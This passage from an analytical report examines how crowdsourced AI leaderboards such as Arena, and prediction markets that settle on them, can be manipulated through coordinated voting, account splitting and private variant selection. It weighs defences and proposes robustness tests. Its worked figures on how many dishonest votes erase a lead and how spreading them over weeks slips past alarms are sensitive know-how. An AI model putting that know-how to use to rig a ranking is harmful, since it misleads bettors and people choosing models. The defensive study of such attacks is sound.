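A minimum vote count stops a handful of lucky votes from putting a model in first place. It does much less against a group voting dishonestly, because the group's votes also count towards the minimum. LMArena's exception for narrow intervals could even help such a group, since dishonest votes that clearly separate a model from its neighbours in the ranking also qualify it for early listing.

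Requiring more votes before publication lengthens the wait, which may be impractical for small sites. LLM Stats' coding arenas had 726 votes in April 2026, so none of their models could have reached 1,000. LMArena shortened the wait by giving each new model five times the usual sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes, but this also made new models easier for dishonest voters to find. Arena does not appear to have published a test of any minimum against coordinated voting.

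An operator can also give two models the same rank while their intervals overlap. Suppose two equally good models have 2,000 votes each and intervals of ±15 points. In a ranking without ties, one extra win can put either ahead. Separating their intervals takes a 30-point gap, or about 190 dishonest votes. In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' audit, separating two models' intervals likewise took far more changes than reversing their order.

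This rule hides some real differences. The gap between these two models has a 95% interval of about ±22 points, so a 25-point lead would be statistically significant but would still count as a tie. Arena compromises by treating models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, while still sorting them by score. Such a tie doesn't protect bettors, because the Polymarket contract that Struct recorded settles on the sorted rank.

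### Weighting voters by reliability

Instead of counting all votes equally, an operator can estimate how reliable each voter is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add a reliability figure θ for each voter *k* to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(*k* prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(a − b)))

A voter with a high reliability θ nearly always prefers the stronger model, a voter with a θ of zero chooses at random, and a voter with a negative θ tends to prefer the weaker one. The method estimates the θs and the models' scores together. Reversing the sign of every θ and every score would fit the votes equally well, so the method requires the θs to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are honest.

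Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 by corrupting up to half of the voters. They randomised the corrupted voters' choices, turned them into ties, reversed them or mixed these treatments. am-ELO cut the disagreement with the original ranking to about 30% of its level under ordinary scoring, except when all the changed votes became ties, which hardly affected any method. The method's score for detecting corrupted voters, which penalises both misses and false alarms, reached 90% to 95%.

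None of these simulated voters was trying to promote one model. A voter who follows the public ranking in nineteen battles and supports the target in the twentieth would look very reliable, and am-ELO would give the twentieth vote extra weight. If the target and its opponent are evenly matched, that vote has no effect on the voter's estimated reliability, because the formula gives each model a 50% chance of winning at any value of θ.

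Estimating reliability also takes many votes per person. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 50, which left 42 voters and 4,321 votes from a dataset of 33,000 votes and 13,000 internet addresses. Losing 87% of the votes makes standard errors about 2.8 times as large. Having so few voters also makes it easier to break the assumption of an honest majority, since 43 accounts with 50 votes each would outnumber them. The method therefore suits a panel of regular judges better than a public site where most people vote a few times.

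### Caps, discounts and split accounts

A cap limits how many of an account's votes count. In the 2023 data, counting at most 50 votes per voter would have removed about 2,200 votes, or 7% of the total, all from the 42 most active people. A discount makes each further vote from an account count less than the one before. It seems fairer than a sudden cutoff, but it gives more influence to anyone who can open more accounts.

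*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos et al., 2026) studies this problem in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), where holders of a blockchain project's tokens vote on how to run it. Normally each token carries one vote, so large holders dominate. Quadratic voting, a proposed remedy, gives a wallet with *w* tokens only √*w* votes. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one wallet gets 100 votes, but if they split the tokens equally among 100 wallets, each wallet gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000.

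Fees reduce the benefit of splitting without removing it. Suppose each extra wallet costs *c* tokens to set up and use. With *A* tokens to spend, the best strategy under quadratic voting is to put *c* tokens in each wallet, which gives

total votes ≈ *A* / (2√*c*)

With the discount, the total still grows in proportion to *A*, and quadrupling the fee only halves it. Bennett and colleagues prove a similar result for every rule that gives a wallet votes based only on its balance, if the cost per wallet is fixed. Charging more for each additional wallet could stop splitting, but the organisation would have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

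They then replayed the ten latest votes in each of five DAOs. In Uniswap, the largest, matching the honest voters' power would have cost an average of $302.6 million under one token, one vote. Under quadratic voting, it would have cost $74,900 if the attacker split the tokens across wallets. The same money in one wallet would have bought less than 0.4% of the power needed. These figures assume that the attack wouldn't raise turnout among honest voters.

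The next table shows how 50 dishonest votes would count under a square-root discount and under a cap of ten votes per account.

| Accounts | Votes from each | Weight with the discount | Weight with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 22 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

At the 10 cents assumed earlier for an account with a confirmed email address, an attacker could spread 50 votes across 50 accounts for $5 and avoid the discount entirely. An honest enthusiast who cast 50 votes from one account would lose 86% of their influence. A cap is also easy to avoid, but it leaves people who vote only a few times at full weight. An operator that can link accounts by device or behaviour could apply either rule to the whole group, which would remove the benefit of splitting votes between accounts.

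Research on financial benchmarks supports the same approach. In the working-paper version of their study, Duffie and Dworczak asked how to calculate a reference price from trades when some traders profit by distorting it. They found that if nobody can detect order splitting, the best benchmark among those that are unbiased and linear in prices weights each trade in proportion to its size. An order then has the same influence whether or not a trader splits it. The equivalent on a leaderboard is to count all votes equally unless the operator has evidence linking the accounts that cast them.

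An operator can still give more weight to votes that are harder to fake. *From Means to Medians* (2025) shows when this makes sense for benchmarks based on prices. If distorting a price costs more the further someone moves it, the benchmark should be an average that gives more weight to prices that are costlier to move. If the main cost is a fixed amount for each price distorted, a weighted median works better. By the same logic, a leaderboard could give votes from phone-verified accounts more weight than anonymous ones. The ranking would then lean towards the preferences of people willing to give a phone number. Because the theory concerns prices, it would also need testing on votes first.

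### Splitting a ranking by language or task

A ranking based mostly on English prompts is of little use to someone choosing a model for Arabic customer service. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places when ranked within language families. Grok 4, one of those five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Splitting the votes by task made much less difference.

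The evidence that language affects rankings is stronger than the evidence for any particular language's ranking. Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes. With 52 models, 50 votes give each model fewer than two battles on average, so large differences between rankings can easily arise by chance. They also measured each ranking's accuracy on the same votes they had used to fit it, which inflates accuracy most for small groups. Random groups produced smaller differences than language groups, but this supports an effect of language only if the random groups were equally small.

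The finding that 72% of decisive votes cancel out is also less striking than it sounds, because close but real differences between models can produce it even if voters split the same way in every language. If voters prefer one model to another by 64 to 36, the 36 votes for the losing model cancel 36 of the votes for the winner, so 72% of the votes cancel out.

Splitting a ranking by category makes it more useful but leaves fewer votes in each category. Suppose a leaderboard has 2,000 votes per model, 5% of them in Korean. The Korean ranking then has 100 votes per model and a standard error of about 35 points. Closing a 10-point gap takes three dishonest votes in the Korean ranking, compared with 59 in the overall ranking. Voters choose the language of their prompts, so a group trying to manipulate the rankings can put all its votes into the smallest category.

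An operator can reduce this risk by combining each model's Korean score with its overall score:

combined score = overall score + *s* × (Korean score − overall score)

The share *s* should be small when the Korean score is uncertain. If models' true Korean scores typically differ from their overall scores by 20 points, a standard error of 35 gives *s* = 20² / (20² + 35²), or about 0.25. A model that trails its rival by 10 points both overall and in Korean then needs about 13 dishonest Korean votes to draw level, instead of three. A small share gives no protection if the models are already level overall, and it understates real strengths in Korean until more votes arrive. If the intervals are still too wide to separate most models, the operator would do better to publish a broader category.

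### Picking the best of several variants

A developer can rise in the ranking without any false votes by testing several versions of a model privately and releasing the one that scores best. Each score depends partly on luck, and the version with the highest score has usually had more luck than the others.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and each receives 2,000 honest votes. Each score has a standard error of about 8 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so if the developer chooses the variant with that score, it looks about 12 points too strong. It would take about 70 dishonest votes to raise a variant's score by the same amount.

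New votes reduce the excess because the luck that helped the variant get selected does not carry over to them. If the platform combines old and new votes, another 2,000 votes halve the excess. If it discards the test votes, the selection effect disappears at once, but the model has few votes for longer.

| Equal variants tested | Excess with 2,000 test votes | After 2,000 fresh votes | After 8,000 fresh votes |
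|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 12 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| 27 | 16 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| 50 | 17 points | 9 points | 3 points |

Real variants usually differ in quality, so more of the gain is genuine. If the ten variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would on average be about 29 points better than the typical variant, and its measured score would be only 4 points too high. The 29-point advantage would remain with fresh votes because Arena's voters really do prefer that variant. It may or may not also be better at other work.

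### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, Shivalika Singh of Cohere Labs and co-authors from Cohere and several universities and institutes accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large developers in this way. They examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They traced 27 private variants on the main board to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that Cohere develops models that compete on the leaderboard.

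The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Based on the published intervals, the scores of identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise, so Arena's reply doesn't refute the criticism.

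The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the benefit. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers assumed among the variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived. The calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck alone. It leaves out the gain from choosing a variant that really suits Arena's voters, which Arena considers a benefit of testing.

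Arena also denied that private testing was an unstated policy. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, had announced in March 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately (LMSYS, 2024). However, Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

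A second complaint was that some models appeared far more often than others. Google and OpenAI each had a model that took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a start-up, exceeded 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. More battles don't raise a model's score by themselves, but they narrow the confidence interval around its score and give its developer more prompts to learn from.

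To estimate the value of those prompts, the researchers trained three versions of a small model. The version trained without Arena data beat a Llama model on 23.5% of the prompts in Arena-Hard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts. The version trained on a mix containing 70% Arena data won on 49.9%, though its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

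The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama, whose training data and code are not public. Arena put the share for all open models at 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain if users' prompts change afterwards. In a simulation with four models, battles shifted from one kind of task to another halfway through, and removing one model at that point changed the final ranking. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible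 but not how large it is on Arena. On small boards, removals can also leave two groups of models with no battles between them, so the votes cannot be used to rank one group against the other.

Soon after Llama 4's release, Arena acknowledged that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the public version and promised to change its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, the developer of a model listed shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again.

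The next table compares the paper's five recommendations with the same policy.

| Recommendation in April 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Developers receive scores privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, with no stated number |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
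| Favour pairs whose results are most uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List all removed models | Public list of retired models |

Arena also changed how it labels scores from private tests. In May 2025, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer with exactly ten variants could therefore have published the 12-point excess without a warning. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". This rule also covers developers who tested ten or fewer models, but Arena no longer says how many votes are enough. The label also doesn't change the model's rank, so readers who look only at the order will miss it.

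Singh, Nan and colleagues presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference after Arena's reply and kept all four main findings, which concerned private testing, unequal sampling, training on Arena data and model removal.

### Delaying publication and settlement

A delay between voting and publication gives an operator time to look for coordinated accounts and stops dishonest voters from seeing immediately whether their votes are working. LMArena's May 2025 policy included such a delay, but LMArena also promised to publish a new model's score as soon as its ranking had settled, so the delay may have been short. If a developer asked for a day's notice, LMArena shared the score privately and waited a day before publishing it. During that day, the developer's employees would know the score while people betting on the rankings would not.

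A delay makes published scores less current, and it helps only if the operator uses the time to check the votes. Otherwise, a group trying to manipulate the ranking only has to finish voting earlier. Arena has not published any evidence on how much manipulation its delay prevented, and its April 2026 policy doesn't mention a delay.

A prediction market can add its own delay by paying out some time after the deadline for votes. For example, it could count only votes cast by noon on 31 December and settle on scores that Arena recalculates a week later, after removing suspicious votes. Moving the vote deadline to 7 January as well would not help, because a bettor could keep adding votes until then. In the Spotify case, waiting three days before paying would have been enough to catch the correction.

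Arena would have to agree to publish the recalculated scores, and traders would wait longer for their money. The contract would also have to specify which corrections count, since scores can change for reasons other than manipulation. In May 2026, for example, Arena began adding votes that it had collected since March but not yet counted. An exchange could count removals of suspicious votes but ignore added votes and changes of method.

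Without Arena's help, an exchange could average the scores from seven daily checks. A burst of votes just before the last check would then affect only one score in seven. A group could start a week earlier, but on a new model its votes would lose much of their effect as honest votes came in. If the model has 2,000 honest votes, 45 dishonest ones raise its score by 7.6 points. After another week at 600 honest votes a day, the same 45 add only 2.5 points. An established model gains too few votes in a week to dilute the dishonest ones much. An exchange could also split the payout when Arena's rank spreads overlap, so that a campaign would gain nothing by changing the order of statistically tied models.

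Contracts that pay as soon as any model reaches a target score, such as Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, are the hardest to protect. A model chosen from ten private variants could pass the target at launch because of its 12-point excess, and the contract would pay even if later votes brought the score back down. An exchange could avoid this by ignoring scores that Arena still marks as preliminary and requiring the model to stay above the target for several weeks.

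## Criteria for calling a ranking manipulation-resistant

Any operator can call a ranking robust, so the claim means little without tests that others can repeat. Financial regulators faced a similar problem with the published figures that determine what borrowers and traders pay, and their standards are a useful starting point for leaderboards used to settle bets.

### What regulators learned from LIBOR

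The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was for decades a leading reference rate for loans and derivatives worldwide. Each day a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks, and the average of the middle estimates became the rate. Banks often had few real loans behind an estimate, so a false one was hard to disprove. Some banks held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR and submitted rates that suited their trading. US and UK regulators fined three banks more than $2.6 billion between June 2012 and February 2013, according to *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). IOSCO, an international association of market regulators, wrote the 19 principles in response to these cases.

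Data sufficiency is the principle that matters most here. A benchmark should rest on an active market with real trades between independent buyers and sellers, though IOSCO doesn't set a minimum number of trades. On a quiet day the administrator may use offers or earlier trades instead, but only if the market is normally active. IOSCO lets small administrators apply many of the principles more lightly, but not this one.

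Like a LIBOR estimate, a vote is free to give and nobody can prove it insincere. But an honest vote is a choice between two real answers, which makes it better evidence than a guess about a loan that never took place. The closest equivalent to an independent trade is a vote by someone who has no stake in either model and doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Several other principles have fairly direct equivalents.

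| IOSCO principle | Equivalent for a leaderboard |
|---|---|
| 6: Compare the size of the underlying market with the trading that depends on it | Compare the number of votes with the money bet on them |
| 8: Generally prefer completed trades to offers, and offers to expert judgement | Prefer human votes to automatic ratings |
| 9: Publish the number and volume of trades behind each figure | Publish the number of votes behind each score |
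| 11: State the minimum data, the procedure for errors and the limits in thin markets | State the minimum votes, the rules for corrections and which ranks are uncertain |
| 14: Accept data only from submitters who follow a code of conduct, and verify their identity | Accept votes only from verified people who follow the rules |
| 16–18: Investigate complaints independently, appoint auditors and keep records for five years | The same |

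Principle 14 fits worst, because it was written for a panel of known firms, while a public leaderboard depends on strangers. IOSCO also asks administrators to disclose conflicts of interest. For a leaderboard, these would include selling evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

Under the voluntary principles, administrators should publish each year how far they comply and explain any departures. In 2014, IOSCO reviewed three administrators of LIBOR-style interest-rate benchmarks and found that they still had work to do, particularly on data sufficiency, Mondo Visione reported.

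### The US rule on contracts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US derivatives exchanges, including the prediction markets registered with it. Under CFTC rules, an exchange may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". If a contract pays cash according to a published index, the exchange must monitor the index and keep checking that its method is suitable. If the exchange finds a threat of manipulation, it must try to address the threat, by changing the contract if necessary. According to the CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement*, the price series used for settlement should be "reliable, acceptable, publicly available, and timely".

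Exchanges mostly apply the rule themselves. Since 2000, they have been able to list a new contract without the regulator's approval by certifying that it complies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). They listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

In 2025, the CFTC's main disputes over event contracts were about whether exchanges should offer bets on sports and elections at all. The risk of rigged outcomes received more attention in 2026. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, CFTC staff issued an advisory in March that singled out contracts whose outcomes depend on one person or a small group, such as the officials at a sports match. InGame quoted the staff's warning that some kinds of contract create "a heightened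 potential for manipulation or price distortion".

In June, the CFTC proposed a rule that would let it reject some contracts for a "particular risk" of manipulation or for unclear settlement terms. The proposal covers contracts that involve activities such as war, crime and gaming, so it probably wouldn't apply to bets on an AI leaderboard. The older rule on susceptibility to manipulation still would, since it applies separately to every listed contract, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes.

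In July, CFTC staff objected to exchanges using one broad template to certify many variations of a contract. Unchained's *CFTC Warns Exchanges Against Template-Style Self-Certifications for Event Contracts* reports that they were concerned such filings don't show whether the exchange has properly evaluated each contract's settlement method and data sources. A monthly series of leaderboard contracts can raise the same problem because the contracts look uniform while the races differ greatly. First place may be secure one month and held by a point or less the next.

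The CFTC also settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market that month. Randall (2026) reports in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* that the former congressman George Santos traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about it. He had to return $17,570 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off CFTC-registered platforms for three years. Leaving aside the ban and legal costs, a penalty about as large as the profit means that a similar scheme would make money on average unless the chance of being caught was above one half.

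In September, staff went further and presumed that contracts on a named person's words or attendance are susceptible to manipulation. Exchanges can still list them if they show adequate safeguards. Randall lists four questions that staff will ask:

- Does the person who decides the outcome have a legal or professional duty that would deter cheating?
- Could someone else put pressure on that person?
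- Can outsiders verify what the person did?
- Has the exchange designed its surveillance and position limits for this particular contract?

A close race on a small leaderboard does badly on these questions. Voters have no professional duty to be honest, a bettor can pay them, and outsiders can't verify their votes. An exchange can monitor its traders but can't see who voted. Thousands of people normally determine a model's score, so the September presumption doesn't cover leaderboards directly. But where 25 people could change first place, the outcome depends on a small group, much as a referee's decision does.

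Some people think the CFTC is not strict enough. Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the law. Enforcement capacity is also limited. A former enforcement director put the division's staff at under 100.

### Six tests for a lead

Neither IOSCO nor the CFTC gives a threshold that an operator could apply to votes. All the tests in the next table are therefore proposals, and the last column shows which ones are based on an idea from a published source.

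| What to measure | Proposed test | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Added votes that change a rank | Declare a lead only if it exceeds the 95% interval for the gap, and publish how many votes would erase it | IOSCO on data sufficiency, without a vote count |
| Cost of those votes | It exceeds what a bettor or developer could expect to gain | IOSCO on the relative size of the two markets |
| Largest effect of one account or linked group | Removing it leaves every declared lead in place | IOSCO on concentrated trading, without a removal test |
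| Smallest campaign that detection reliably catches | It is smaller than the campaign that would erase the lead | Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, for single accounts only |
| Time to correct | Removing bad votes takes less time than the gap between the last vote and the payout | None; IOSCO asks only for an error procedure |
| Data that outsiders can check | An independent auditor can reproduce the scores and repeat the other tests | IOSCO on published methods, audits and records |

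These tests apply to a particular lead on a particular date, because some ranks are more fragile than others and a safe lead may become unsafe once people have bet $100,000 on it. Operators should call a whole leaderboard manipulation-resistant only if every order it publishes passes.

For the third test, an operator can adapt the data-dropping audit by removing one linked group at a time instead of searching for the worst set of votes.

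### An audit with 3,000 votes per model

Suppose a leaderboard has 30 models with 3,000 votes each and pairs them evenly. Model A leads model B by 10 points, and each has won about half its battles. Each score has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the standard error of the gap is 6.3 × √2, or about 9 points. The 95% interval for the gap is therefore 10 ± 18 points. Because this interval includes zero, the operator should report a tie.

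According to the formula for added votes, about 90 dishonest votes would erase the lead, and about 260 would put B far enough ahead to look significantly better. B appears in one battle in 15, so casting 90 votes takes about 1,350 battles.

At the prices assumed earlier, 135 phone-verified accounts cost $135, wages add $56 and a detector adds $440, for a total of about $630. A bettor with 10,000 shares in model B would collect $10,000 if B finished first, so the lead fails the cost test by a wide margin.

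Suppose the operator's largest linked group is a university class whose members have cast 60 votes in battles involving A and chose A 45 times. Without those votes, A's score falls by about 3.5 points. The order doesn't change, but the class accounts for about a third of the lead. The students may honestly like A's answers, so this is a reason to publish a tie, not to delete their votes.

For detection, the operator can compare B's recent win rate with its normal one. This works even if every dishonest vote comes from a different account. Suppose B receives 600 honest votes a week. If *k* dishonest wins arrive in the same week, the pooled test from the search for coordinated accounts gives

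z ≈ *k* / √(600 + *k*)

With an alarm at z = 3, the operator can expect about two false alarms a year across 30 models. A campaign of 90 votes produces an average z of about 3.4 and sets off the alarm about two times in three. A campaign must have about 120 votes for the alarm to catch it 95% of the time. If the group spreads its 90 votes over four weeks, a test on the full four weeks catches it only about one time in nine. The lead therefore fails the detection test, because a campaign large enough to erase it can easily go unnoticed.

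These figures assume that the operator knows B's normal win rate. On a new leaderboard it probably doesn't, so real detection would be worse.

Whether a ranking passes the time test depends on how quickly the operator's staff can investigate an alarm and how soon the bet pays out. If staff need three days and the exchange pays an hour after checking the leaderboard, even a perfect alarm is too late. The CFTC allows exchanges up to 12 months to finish investigating a possible rule violation, which may be long enough to punish a trader but not to correct a payout.

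### The same lead with 50,000 votes per model

Most of the results change when each model has 50,000 votes and the lead is still 10 points. The next table assumes honest votes arrive in the same proportion as before, so B gets 10,000 a week.

| Result | 3,000 votes per model | 50,000 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the lead | 10 ± 18 points | 10 ± 4 points |
| Votes that reduce the lead to a statistical tie | Already a tie | 840 |
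| Votes that erase the lead | 90 | 1,480 |
| Votes that put B significantly ahead | 260 | 2,150 |
| Battles needed to erase the lead | 1,350 | 22,200 |
| Cost of erasing the lead | $630 | $3,600 |
| Effect of the university class on A's score | 3.5 points | 0.2 points |
| One-week campaign caught 95% of the time | 120 votes | 470 votes |
| Four-week campaign caught 95% of the time | 230 votes | 940 votes |

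The operator can now report that A leads B. The lead also passes the detection test, because erasing it takes 1,480 votes and the alarm reliably catches a campaign of 940 votes, even one spread over four weeks. As a pool grows, the number of votes needed to erase a lead rises faster than the number that can go undetected among honest votes.

However, a four-week campaign of 840 votes could turn A's lead into a statistical tie, with a fair chance of avoiding the alarm. A cautious operator would call the order secure, but not the size of the lead.

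A ranking still fails the cost test if the platform acts too slowly. Spending $3,600 to collect $10,000 is attractive when the exchange pays before anyone removes the votes. A 1,480-vote campaign is almost certain to set off the alarm, so if the exchange waits for the investigation, the bettor probably loses both the campaign cost and the stake. A larger pool of votes can't replace this delay in settlement, and the delay alone wouldn't protect the smaller pool, where the alarm often doesn't go off.

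Both models need the larger pool of votes. If A has 50,000 votes but B is new and has 3,000, the interval for the gap is still ±13 points, and about 90 votes for B erase A's lead.

### Gaming the tests, opening the data and checking identities

Operators could pass the tests without making their rankings harder to manipulate. An operator could retire a close rival, which widens the gap between the remaining models. Adding 30 weak models halves how often B appears and so doubles the number of battles a campaign needs, but a developer's new model may be shown more often anyway. An operator could also pass by assuming high account prices. CFTC staff have criticised template filings, which suggests that self-assessment easily becomes routine paperwork.

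Publishing the measured numbers is better than awarding a badge because readers can compare the numbers with their own stakes. The exact detection limit should stay private, since a group that knew it could stay just below it. An independent auditor can still confirm that the limit is lower than the number of votes needed to erase a lead. The auditor should also check the price assumptions and choose which leads to test.

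Open data creates a harder conflict because public votes can help both manipulators and outsiders checking the ranking. In the most realistic test by Min and colleagues, hiding the vote history reduced the gain from omnipresent voting but did not eliminate it. Jenny Huang and colleagues used public votes to find fragile ranks, which outsiders could not do if the votes were secret.

The operator can publish each model's vote count immediately, since readers can use it to judge how uncertain a score is and it gives attackers little help in choosing battles. The operator can withhold detailed pair records until after a bet settles. Attackers could still use those records in their next campaign, because old votes stay in the fit, but they wouldn't have the newest ones. An auditor could examine the full records in the meantime. IOSCO accepts a similar compromise and doesn't expect benchmark administrators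 to disclose all their proprietary information.

Strict identity checks can change a ranking by changing who votes. IOSCO asks administrators both to verify submitters and to ensure they are representative, which is much easier with a panel of banks than with anonymous volunteers. If a check drove away 30% of votes, and those voters differed from the rest by about 18 points, as experts and crowdworkers did in Jha's data, a model's score would shift by about 5 points. That is half of A's lead, and the same shift that 45 dishonest votes would cause in the smaller pool.

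An operator could measure this effect by requiring the check for a random half of visitors and comparing the two sets of scores. With 1,500 votes per model in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, far too large to detect a 5-point shift. With 25,000 in each half, it is about 3 points, which is barely small enough. The operator of a small leaderboard therefore can't tell which models a universal identity check has helped or harmed, and would do better to require the check only from accounts that already look suspicious.
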